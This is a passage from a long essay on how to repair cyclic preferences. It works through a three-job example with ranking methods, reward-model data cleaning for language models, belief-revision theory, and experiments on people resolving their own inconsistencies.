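| B over C | 2 | −8/3 | 14/3 |
| C over A | 4 | −2/3 | 14/3 |

The squares of the margins add up to 84, and the cyclic remainder accounts for seven ninths of this. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They say that when the remainder is large, it may be impossible to assign any reasonable overall ranking. By that standard, Lena should put little trust in the order A, C, B.

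With more options, the remainder can also show where the conflict is. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, food lovers disagree about how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to order caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then occur among closely ranked items, so only the order of the two groups is reliable. A repair could keep that order and leave the order within each group open. Some cycles involve more than three options and occur only because nobody compared certain pairs. HodgeRank separates these from the cycles among three options, so a programmer can see that part of the conflict might disappear, or become easier to locate, if the person answered more questions.

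The Bradley-Terry model also gives each option one score, but treats a person's answers as random. The probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

P(*i*, *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>),

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of option *i*. The usual way to fit the model is to find the scores that make the observed answers most probable. At those scores, the number of wins that the model expects for each option equals the number it actually had. In Lena's answers, A won 12 times, C won 11 times and B won 7 times. Since each offer took part in 20 comparisons, the scores follow the same order, at about 0.28 for A, 0.14 for C and −0.41 for B.

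| Pair | Lena's answers | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% |
| B over C | 60% | 37% |
| C over A | 70% | 47% |

The fitted model predicts the opposite majority on two of the three pairs. But its output is just three scores, so someone who reads them without comparing the predictions with the tallies will not know that there was a cycle.

### Why the methods disagree

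Least squares and Bradley-Terry rank A above C, against seven of Lena's ten answers about that pair, and C above B, against six of ten. Their ranking contradicts 14 answers in total, while Kemeny's contradicts ten. The rankings differ because A beat B by so much. Kemeny's rule counts that margin only as a reason to keep A above B. The scoring methods also count it as evidence that A is a very good offer, which raises A relative to C.

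This is reasonable if Lena judges all three jobs on a single scale and her answers are noisy readings of it, but much less so if she thinks about pay when comparing A with B and about her family when comparing C with A. In that case, the fact that A pays much more than B is not evidence of how she weighs pay against family.

Least squares also assumes that strengths of preference add up. If Lena prefers A to B by 8 and B to C by 2, she should prefer A to C by 10. If the first two margins were both 8, the third would have to be 16, which is impossible with ten answers. Jiang and colleagues also allow log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the answers on each side, which has no such limit. With log-odds, Lena's order is still A, C, B.

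The scoring methods can also change a person's ranking when there is no cycle to repair. Suppose Lena had chosen A over B six times in ten, A over C six times in ten, and B over C every time. Her majority preferences would give the order A, B, C, and Kemeny's rule would not change them. But least squares would give B a score of 8/3 and A only 4/3, and Bradley-Terry would also put B first. Both methods make the smallest change by their own measure, but they stay close to the size of the margins rather than to which option she chose more often in each pair.

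The order A, C, B also depends on the decision to square the errors. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant that minimises the absolute errors instead, because it is less sensitive to a few extreme values. For Lena, this variant produces a tie between all six rankings. The errors on her three pairs must add up to 14, and any way of dividing 14 among them gives the same total as long as none is negative. Changing a single answer could also change the order, since least squares would put C first if Lena had chosen C over A eight times instead of seven.

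Lena could settle some of this herself. If she sees her answers as rough readings of one overall judgment, that would favour Bradley-Terry. If she wants to overrule as few of her answers as possible, that would favour Kemeny's rule, though whether a small margin means that a preference matters less to her is a separate question. If she accepts neither view, the programmer's choice of method determines which job she gets.

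### Repairing the data that train language models

Developers of language models use the same methods on a much larger scale. They collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers. They then use its scores to train the language model. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, so they remove cycles whether or not anyone has looked for them.

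Some developers also clean the comparisons first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, propose a method called REPAIR. It first gives each item a win-loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it appears in. Lena's offers A, B and C would get 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, which again gives the order A, C, B. REPAIR then replaces the original comparisons with all those the ranking implies, except ties. A further step adds a reversed version of each comparison, where the question is which item is worse.

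The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons between summaries of the same text. These needed little repair, because 98.4% of the sampled groups of five summaries contained no cycle. The researchers therefore reversed 10% of the judgments at random, which lowered the share without a cycle to 87.6%. REPAIR raised it to 100% and expanded the data from 14,800 comparisons to 30,900. The researchers then trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different versions of the data and tested each on 200 examples.

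| Training data | Agreement with human judgments | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice when the order is swapped | Consistent when asked which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

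Repair made the model more consistent but not closer to human judgments. In another experiment, the researchers cut the repaired data to the size of the noisy data. The share of groups without a cycle rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, while agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. The researchers attribute the fall to information lost in the cut, but with 200 test examples it could also be chance. Replacing the win-loss rate with Bradley-Terry or Elo, the chess rating system, gave agreement of 71.2% and 71.4%, about the same as without repair.

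The researchers reversed the judgments themselves, so they knew the original answers. A more direct test of the repair would count how many of those answers it restored. The results above are about the trained models, and a model can become more consistent even if the repair removed the wrong comparisons.

Using the win-loss rate can also change judgments that don't conflict. Liu and colleagues point out that if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, then B and C get the same rate, so REPAIR drops the judgment that B is better than C. REPAIR can even reverse a judgment. Suppose P and Q both beat B, B beats C, and C beats both R and S. These judgments are consistent, but B has one win and two losses while C has two wins and one loss. REPAIR would therefore place C above B, even though B won the only direct comparison between them.

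Consistency is still useful for some purposes. Many sorting programs save time by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. On a second dataset, on the relevance of search results, a sorting program used the judgments of the model trained on repaired data, and the correlation between its rankings and the reference rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.61. This is a good reason to repair a program's judgments, but a person choosing between three jobs doesn't need to save comparisons.

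In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct comparisons by checking them against a reference model instead of looking for cycles. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small part of the data under detailed rules, using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more of it, guided by similar examples people had already checked. The researchers trained a reward model on the results and repeated the process eight times, focusing on the kinds of comparison the reward model got wrong.

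In the second stage, the researchers used the best reward model to check the remaining data. If it gave the recorded winner a better than even chance, the comparison could stay without further checking. If not, a group of language models decided which answer was better. A second reference model, trained only on comparisons that people had checked, provided another filter. The researchers kept 26 million comparisons and discarded 14 million. Reversing discarded comparisons and adding them back to the training data raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

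That is strong evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong by the standards of the benchmarks, which cover factual accuracy, safety and general human preferences. Careful human checking seems to have mattered a lot. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points, and those who followed the full rules and used the tools improved it by 3.2.

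But a comparison can conflict with the reference model and still be consistent with everything else the person believes. When only one of two programs solves a problem, a label that favours the broken one is a mistake, and correcting it is harmless. If someone prefers the plainer of two poems, though, a conflict with the reference model shows only that their taste is unusual, and reversing the label replaces their judgment with a more typical one. Such a procedure could reverse Lena's preference for the job near her family because most people would take the money, even if her preferences contained no cycle.

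The reference model also gives each answer a single score, so its scores must contradict at least one label in any cycle of three. The language models might confirm that label when they check it, but a real cycle will always look like an error to investigate.

### Models that keep the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build a reward model that can represent cycles instead of removing them. It calculates the strength of preference for answer *i* over answer *j* as

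*s*(*i*, *j*) = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r*<sub>*j*</sub>) + **v**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>**W** **v**<sub>*j*</sub>,

and converts this into a probability with the same curve as Bradley-Terry. The first part is an ordinary difference in scores. In the second part, each answer has a vector **v** of length one, and the matrix **W** ensures that exchanging the two answers changes the sign. In the simplest case, the vectors are arrows on a circle, and the second part depends on the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows placed 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each answer beats the next by the same amount. The model can also make the cyclic part stronger for some questions than for others.

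Lena's margins have the same structure. The gap of 10/3 between the scores of A and B plus the cyclic remainder of 14/3 equals her margin of 8, and the other two pairs work the same way. A program that stores both the scores and the remainder can therefore recover all three of her original margins.

An earlier model used only the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length of the vectors, there are some cycles for which that model cannot also represent an answer that beats every member. Adding a score solves this, because a high enough score outweighs the cyclic part. They tested the combination on artificial data with four answers to each question, where three formed a cycle and the fourth beat all three. Both kinds of model learned to recognise the best answer first and then the cycle, but the combined model learned the best answer faster and was more accurate at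 the end.

The gains on ordinary data are small. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick out good answers, the combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model and 71.0% with a larger one, 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points above the best competing models. Gains of this size are weak evidence for the design, because removing one of the features that Huang and colleagues recommend raised the larger model's score by 0.6 points in one setting. The gains also do not show that people have cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues found that the arrows did not balance around the circle as their theory requires, and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

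A model that keeps the cycle still needs a rule for choosing. Huang and colleagues train language models towards a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture of answers that no other answer beats on average. They give the ranking extra weight at the start of training and increase the influence of the cyclic part in later rounds. A mixture is practical for a language model because it answers many questions and can vary its answers.

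With margins of 8, 2 and 4, the equilibrium is a lottery that gives Lena job A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Kemeny's rule and least squares both rank B last, but the lottery makes B twice as likely as A because C is the most likely result, and B usually beats C while A usually loses to it. The lottery reverses none of her three preferences, but she has to choose only once, and few people would want to choose a job this way. If Lena would not, using the lottery imposes on her as much as breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point would.

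## Which of the conflicting attitudes should give way

Kemeny's rule puts the job near Lena's family first, and least squares puts the best-paid job first. Both rankings are transitive, so transitivity cannot tell her which rule to use. The same difficulty arises for any repair, for the following reasons:

1. Coherence rules out holding certain attitudes together, but does not determine which of them to give up.
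2. A repair has to give up at least one of them.
3. To choose which, it needs an order of entrenchment, which ranks attitudes by how much they resist being given up.
4. If the person's standpoint does not supply this order, the procedure's designer does.

If all this is right, a repair can track Lena's standpoint only where that standpoint determines which comparisons matter more. Even procedures that seem to use no ranking, because they choose at random or delete every attitude involved in a conflict, treat Lena's three comparisons as equally entrenched, and she may not agree that they are.

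### Requirements on combinations

John Broome, the philosopher who described Maurice's travels, gives the standard account of why coherence leaves the choice open. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he argues that many requirements of rationality have wide scope, which means that they apply to a combination of attitudes rather than to any one of them. Suppose a woman intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it. There are two ways to state what rationality requires of her:

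- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if she has this intention and this belief, she intends to leave now).
- Narrow scope: if she has this intention and this belief, rationality requires that she intend to leave now.

On the wide-scope reading, she can comply by leaving or by dropping her plan to catch the train, while on the narrow-scope reading she can comply only by leaving, however foolish the journey is.

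A narrow-scope rule gives definite instructions, but following them does not repair a cycle. Suppose the rule is that anyone who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, must prefer the first to the third. Lena prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her first two preferences require her to prefer A to C. Her preferences for B over C and C over A require her to prefer B to A, and those for C over A and A over B require her to prefer C to B. If she followed all three instructions, she would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is another cycle.

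Broome thinks some ways of restoring coherence are better than others. If someone believes she ought to visit her father but does not intend to, it is permissible for her to form the intention because of the belief, but not to drop the belief because she lacks the intention. A repair procedure could follow this rule without favouring any particular values. But the rule depends on the different roles of beliefs and intentions, so it does not settle which of Lena's three comparisons should give way, since they are all attitudes of the same kind.

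### Entrenchment in belief revision

The theory of belief revision is a branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1988) gave the standard account of entrenchment in *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment*. They rank sentences under these conditions:

- The order is transitive.
- If *p* entails *q*, then *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, because nobody can give up *q* and consistently keep *p*.
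- "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts.
- Sentences that the person does not believe come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the top.

When the person gives up *p*, they keep another belief *q* if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*. This is because "*p* or *q*" amounts to "if *p* is false, *q* is true", which the person needs to keep believing *q* without *p*.

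Suppose Lena used to prefer A to B and B to C, but now finds that she prefers C to A. She has to give up *p*, "I do not prefer C to A", which follows from her two old preferences. Suppose also that her preference for A over B has an entrenchment of 3 and her preference for B over C has an entrenchment of 1. If nothing else supports *p*, its entrenchment is 1, because it depends on both. "*p*, or I prefer A to B" follows from the firmer preference alone, so its entrenchment is at least 3, which is higher than that of *p*, and Lena keeps that preference. "*p*, or I prefer B to C" has an entrenchment of only 1, the same as *p*, so she gives up her preference for B over C. If both old preferences had an entrenchment of 1, she would lose both.

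Gärdenfors and Makinson prove that every entrenchment order produces a way of giving up beliefs that satisfies the standard rules of the theory, and that every method satisfying those rules corresponds to some entrenchment order. A programmer may therefore have written a procedure that relies on such an order without having heard of entrenchment.

The theory does not explain where the order comes from. It also gives priority to new information, so it always keeps Lena's latest comparison. Sven Ove Hansson has studied a different operation, consolidation, which removes a contradiction from a set without treating any item as new. Consolidation still needs a way to select what to remove.

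Hansson's *Changes in Preference* (1995) extends belief revision to preferences, with separate operations for adding or removing a preference and for adding or removing an option. When a preference changes, it can be unclear which option has moved. If Lena ranked three jobs A, B, C and now prefers C to A, either C has risen to the top or A has fallen to the bottom. Each change reverses two comparisons, so we can't choose between them by counting reversals. Hansson's revision can therefore take a further input that specifies which options should move, and Lena may be able to supply it. C has risen if she has just learned that job C is ten minutes from her parents' house, and A has fallen if she has learned that job A involves working every weekend. In either case, a fact she already treats as a reason determines the revision, so the repair follows her own standpoint.

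### Street on conflicting values

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Street looks first to the person's own judgments about trade-offs, which are often implicit. Her example, which Greif quotes, is Alex, who enjoys smoking and also values his future health. His judgment about how much future health the pleasure is worth may settle what he should do. But that judgment can be mistaken. If Alex cares a great deal about projects he has planned for his seventies, he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him.

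Suppose Lena's jobs pay £60,000 for A, £50,000 for B and £45,000 for C. She judges that the interesting work in B is worth £8,000 a year to her, and that living near her family, as C allows, is worth £12,000. On these figures B is worth £58,000 and C £57,000, so the order is A, B, C and she should give up her preference for C over A. But two years ago she turned down an extra £18,000 a year because it meant moving away from her family. If she still thinks being near them is worth that much, C is worth £63,000 and comes first.

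When trade-offs do not decide the matter, Street gives priority to the judgment that is more deeply the person's own. According to the handout *Applications in Metaethics*, she measures depth by how strongly the person holds a judgment and "how close to the center of her total web of normative judgments" it lies. The handout's example is Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili contains peanuts. The judgment about the chili gives way because her judgment about her health supports, and is supported by, many of her other judgments.

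This rule compares one judgment with another, and the handout notes that it would need changing to handle conflicts among three or more. No two comparisons in Lena's cycle conflict, so the rule as stated leaves all three in place. It could be extended to give up the shallowest member of any conflicting set, but if one comparison belongs to two cycles, keeping it might mean giving up two shallower ones. Someone would then have to decide whether its depth outweighs both of theirs. Greif raises the same problem using the example of a woman whose sexual orientation conflicts with several weaker values, including her religion and her fear of rejection. He argues that the concept of valuing is too vague to determine whether one strong value outweighs many weaker ones.

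Street denies that giving priority to deeper judgments brings in a value of her own. She argues that the question is what this person has reason to do, and that a person is in an important sense identified with her strongest and most central values. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that saying a person's identity determines her reasons requires a further normative assumption. Street's reply explains why Lena's values should count and her programmer's should not, but not why strength and centrality are the right measures of depth, or how to combine them when they conflict.

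Comparing depth does not resolve every conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* points out that depth cannot settle the diner's conflicting judgments about soup and salad, because she holds both weakly and neither is connected to her larger projects. Street accepts that there may be real dilemmas, though she suspects many apparent ones come from ignorance. She also allows for radical choice, which is based on no reason at all.

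If Lena's standpoint doesn't supply an order, the designer does, unless Lena makes a radical choice and simply decides. Her decision would then be a new attitude that her earlier ones did not require. She could also decline to repair anything. The blog post *envisioning morality as a network* maps its author's own moral beliefs and keeps two that are in tension, because he thinks deleting either would make the map worse. Lena has to pick a job, but she can still care about what the other jobs offered.

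### Testing four measures

Besides strength and centrality, a programmer could measure how entrenched a preference is by how stable it has been or whether the person approves of having it.

| Measure | A over B | B over C | C over A | Preference given up | Job ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt strength, out of 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | B over C | C |
| Weeks without a change | 8 | 6 | 1 | C over A | A |
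| Plans that depend on it | 6 | 3 | 1 | C over A | A |
| Does she approve of it? | No | Yes | Yes | A over B | B |

A preference may feel strong because the comparison is easy. Lena can compare two salaries at a glance, but weighing interesting work against time with her family takes thought. She may therefore feel most certain that she prefers A to B, even if pay matters least to her. Greif also argues that giving priority to stronger values is not part of what it is to value something. He imagines Joe, who values a long life more than smoking but starts from his wish to smoke and concludes that he need not live longer. Joe is reasoning badly, but he still values both things. If Greif is right, Street cannot justify this priority the way she justifies the rule about means and ends.

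Judging preferences by their stability counts against those that have changed for a good reason. Lena's father fell ill last week, and since then she has preferred C to A. This preference is her newest, but it may be the one that matters most to her. Frequent changes of answer are not a reliable sign of a shallow preference either, since the answers Boerstler and colleagues collected about kidney patients tended to vary most when the choice was hard.

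The number of dependent plans is a rough measure of centrality. Lena has looked at a flat, priced a car and planned a holiday, assuming she will earn A's salary. These plans depend on her preferring A to B, but she would happily drop them all if she took another job. The count also depends on how someone lists the plans. If a programmer records the flat's rent, deposit and furniture separately, Lena's preference for A over B counts as more entrenched even though what she wants hasn't changed.

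The last measure uses second-order attitudes, which are attitudes towards one's own attitudes. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people can want to be moved by some of their desires and not by others. Lena disapproves of caring about money, so she would like her preference for A over B to have less influence. But suppose she picked up this disapproval from a friend at university, has never acted on it, and was miserable the last time she was short of money. Her disapproval would then be shallower than the preference she disapproves of. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson made the related objection to Frankfurt that second-order desires are also desires, so being second-order does not give them special authority.

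The measures are still useful, since each will often pick out what a person cares about most. But Lena may have good reasons, by her own standards, to reject any of them in a particular case. A programmer who applies one without checking for such reasons imposes it on her.

### Who chooses the measure

The programmer could let Lena choose how to measure which attitudes are more entrenched. She might say that older preferences deserve more weight, since she has regretted sudden decisions in the past. But this is another of her attitudes, and it may conflict with her view that an illness in the family should override old plans. To decide which of these should give way, she again needs a measure of entrenchment, and if she bases it on a further attitude, the same question arises about that attitude.

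Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses a similar problem for idealizing subjectivism, the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. Different ways of idealising someone, such as giving them more information or more time to think, may produce different results. If Lena uses her present attitudes to choose the process, she gives them an authority that the process was supposed to test. If the choice is based on her idealised attitudes, someone must already have chosen a way to idealise her. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give such processes, but he doubts that idealizing subjectivism provides a single privileged standard.

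Humean constructivists have a good reply to part of this. Street says that Alex's judgment about trade-offs has to stand up to his other normative judgments, and these need not be judgments about measures. Lena can test her rule about older preferences against her concern for her father, her past regrets and her views about particular decisions. She can then test any of those against the rest. She doesn't have to treat any attitude as final, and she can stop testing when her attitudes agree.

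However, they may not agree, or they may agree in different ways depending on where she starts. Greif thinks this threatens the whole theory. He argues that constructivism implies people have no reasons at all unless they have a judgment about the order in which to consider their values. This seems too strong, because a conclusion that holds in every order doesn't require such a judgment. Ann still has reason to buy her calculator if nothing else she values counts against it.

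The same idea gives a stricter test for repair. Let *M* be the set of entrenchment orders that Lena's other attitudes do not rule out. Her standpoint settles a comparison if the repair keeps it under every order in *M*. If *M* contains the orders given by all four measures in the table, nothing is settled, because the repair drops each of her comparisons under at least one of them. But suppose her father's illness leads her to reject stability and the number of plans as measures. Repair by felt strength then ranks the jobs C, A, B, and repair by approval ranks them B, C, A. Both put C above A, so her standpoint rules out A, the best-paid job, and leaves her to choose between B and C.

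This does not require Lena to endorse any one measure, so it avoids the regress when the remaining orders agree. But whoever lists the measures still has some influence. A programmer who leaves out a measure Lena would have accepted may make her standpoint look more definite than it is. And when the remaining orders disagree, Carlsmith is right that Lena has to choose and that no procedure can find the answer for her.

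### Whether a coherent order lies beneath the answers

The problem would be easier if Lena already had a complete order of preference and her answers were imperfect evidence of it. The goal of the repair could then be to recover that order, and the right measure of entrenchment would be the one that did so most reliably.

Psychological experiments give reasons to doubt that people always have such an order. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) had people choose between paired gambles and also set a price on each one. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a one-third chance of winning $16 and a two-thirds chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $4.00. People often chose the safer gamble but set a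 higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher every time they chose the safer one in a pair.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often build their preferences as they answer. Naming a price for a gamble draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing between gambles draws attention to the chance of winning. Asking Lena how much each job is worth might therefore favour job A, even if she would choose C when asked to pick one. Neither question is obviously the correct way to find out what she prefers.

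Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, found that only about a tenth of these reversals came from intransitive (cyclic) preferences. Most arose because people priced the riskier gamble above sums of money they would choose over it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the method of asking changes the answer than that preferences are cyclic. They also do not show that people have no settled preferences. Almost anyone would choose the better paid of two otherwise identical jobs, however an interviewer asked the question.

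Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) make a broader objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat people's choices as coherent preferences distorted by psychological errors. They think this amounts to assuming that everyone contains a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They describe a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. A similar customer with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control might still want whichever is at the front, because seeing it first makes it more appealing. This need not involve any mistake in reasoning, so correcting the first customer's mistakes need not leave him with a single preference between cake and fruit.

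In his reply, *On the Econ within*, Daniel Hausman (2016) agrees that economists should not assume an inner rational agent, but argues that they can correct preferences without one. If a customer picks a cake because she wrongly believes it contains no nuts, an economist can ask what she would have picked had she known. The economist needs a view about this mistake but does not have to assume that a complete ranking is hidden in her mind.

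Hausman is right about cases like this, which resemble Street's example of the organism and the poisonous plant. But his reply does not show that correcting every mistake would leave a coherent order. Lena's cycle might disappear if she learned more or thought longer, but a programmer isn't entitled to assume it would.

### Separating values from mistakes

Even if Lena has a coherent order, her behaviour may not reveal it. Greif describes a version of this problem where Alex says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking, fully aware of his plans for later life. Alex may be underestimating how much he values his health, or he may now value it less. Greif argues that constructivism provides no way to tell which is true. If Alex's values have changed, he has made no mistake by his own standards.

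Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which states what the person would do in every situation. A reward function *R* represents the person's values, and a planner *p* represents how the person turns values into actions, including any mistakes. An observer who knows π wants to find the *p* and *R* that produced it, so that

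*p*(*R*) = π.

The trouble is that many different pairs satisfy this equation. Lena's cyclic answers fit all of the following:

- She is perfectly rational and values giving exactly those answers in exactly those situations.
- She is perfectly irrational, always does what she values least, and has the opposite values.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces those answers regardless.

Since all these explanations predict the same behaviour, watching Lena for longer cannot rule any of them out.

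One might hope to reject them because they are less simple than the ordinary explanation, that she has reasonable values and sometimes makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work. They measure simplicity by *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Anyone who has the true planner and reward function can run one on the other to produce π. So, for some constant *c*,

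*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*.

Each of the strange explanations can in turn be written down from π with a few fixed lines of code. The first, for example, only needs an instruction to reward whatever π does. For some other constant *c*′,

*K*(strange pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*′ ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c* + *c*′.

The constants do not depend on who the person is, so the strange explanations are never much more complex than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably much more complex than the strange ones, because it also separates the person's values from her mistakes. The constants do depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short, but only if they already knew which explanation was true.

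Asking Lena does not avoid the problem, because in this framework speech is behaviour too. If she says that one of her answers was a mistake, the observer has to assume that such remarks are a good guide to her values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and argue that an observer cannot infer values without making assumptions of this kind.

The result shows that a program with only Lena's tallies needs further assumptions to infer her values from them. Kemeny's rule, for instance, overrules as few answers as possible, which is a sensible way to recover her values only if most of her answers express them. Lena may accept this assumption about herself, but no one can establish it from the tallies alone. The result is compatible with Lena having values and with some interpretations of her being better than others. People interpret one another successfully every day, largely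 because they share assumptions about what regret, hesitation and embarrassment mean.

### A fact about what follows

According to Humean constructivism, people's reasons are what follows from their standpoint. Things can follow even from a disorderly standpoint, so the view does not require a hidden ranking that causes people's answers. Similarly, the axioms of geometry had consequences before anyone worked them out. If Lena thinks that her father's illness matters more than money, and learns that only job C would let her help him, she may have reason to choose C over A even though no earlier ranking contained that result.

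Street's view does, however, depend on some normative judgments entailing or being incompatible with others. Sankaran points this out and argues that Street needs to explain these relations. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Street's paper, rejects her definition of constructivism in terms of a standpoint and gives the central role to standards of correct reasoning. On either approach, Lena's attitudes aren't enough to determine her reasons, because something must also determine which conclusions those attitudes support.

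Conflicting plans cause a problem for the test that Schwartz and Velasco applied to Ann and her calculator, because it considers only situations in which a person carries out all her plans. Suppose Lena plans to take the best-paid job and also plans to take the one nearest her family. She can take only one job and knows that these are different, so there is no possible situation in which she carries out both plans. Every intention, even one to join a circus, then follows trivially.

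Logicians avoid this result by finding every consistent part of an inconsistent set that would become inconsistent if anything else from the set were added. They accept only what follows from all of these parts. For Lena's cycle, each such part contains two of her three comparisons. The parts give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which have no comparison in common, so nothing follows about which job is better. If her other attitudes count against giving up her preference for C over A, only BCA and CAB remain, and it follows that C is better than A. To choose between B and C, a program would need a reason that Lena has not given it.

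## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

If Lena's standpoint does not settle which comparison to drop, a program can show her the cycle and let her decide. Researchers have run similar experiments since the 1960s, mostly with gambles rather than jobs. Participants make choices that break a principle, see the conflict, and can then change their choices, reject the principle, or change nothing.

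### Early experiments with arguments

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives choices designed to get them to break five principles of decision theory. The executives read arguments for and against the principles, discussed them with him for about half an hour, and could then change their answers. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the choices agreed with the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. It adds that later researchers avoided free discussion because an experimenter can steer people without meaning to.

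Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They tested the principle of independence, that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which one a person prefers. For example, someone who prefers a concert ticket to a book should also prefer a coin toss between the ticket and a cake to a coin toss between the book and the cake. Participants mostly kept choices that broke independence, even after reading arguments for independence. In a further experiment, participants found the argument against independence more convincing, although on one of the two problems most chose as independence requires.

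Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that Slovic and Tversky had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices. But Humphrey and Kruse reached similar conclusions in 2024 and 2025 with modern methods.

### Choosing rules before choosing gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people what they thought of each principle before showing them any conflict. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They saw pictures of rules, in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles that could pay up to $30, and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Any decision could determine their payment, so accepting a bad rule could cost them money.

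The six standard rules were transitivity and these five:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B.
- Dominance: choose the gamble that offers the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble does not change the choice.
- Branch independence: replacing a part that both gambles share does not change the choice.
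- Consistency: whoever chooses A over B does so every time.

Some people might accept any rule, to please the experimenter or to avoid making a choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore included six control rules, each the reverse of a standard rule. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C over A, which completes a cycle. Participants accepted standard rules about 85% of the time and control rules about 10% of the time. They accepted transitivity 83% of the time and its reverse 11% of the time.

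Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules. Accepting a rule did not make people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, and the difference could be due to chance. Of the people who accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once.

Finally, the researchers showed participants each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change any of the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

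| Rule | Conflicts | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
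| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| All control rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% | 27% |

When people resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time and dropped the rule the rest of the time. With control rules, they changed their choices 36% of the time. Nobody changed their choices to fit reversed transitivity. Most participants who accepted transitivity were therefore more willing to give up the choices that broke it than the rule itself.

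Participants could change any of the three choices in a cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not report which ones people changed or why, so a programmer cannot learn from the results how to break Lena's cycle.

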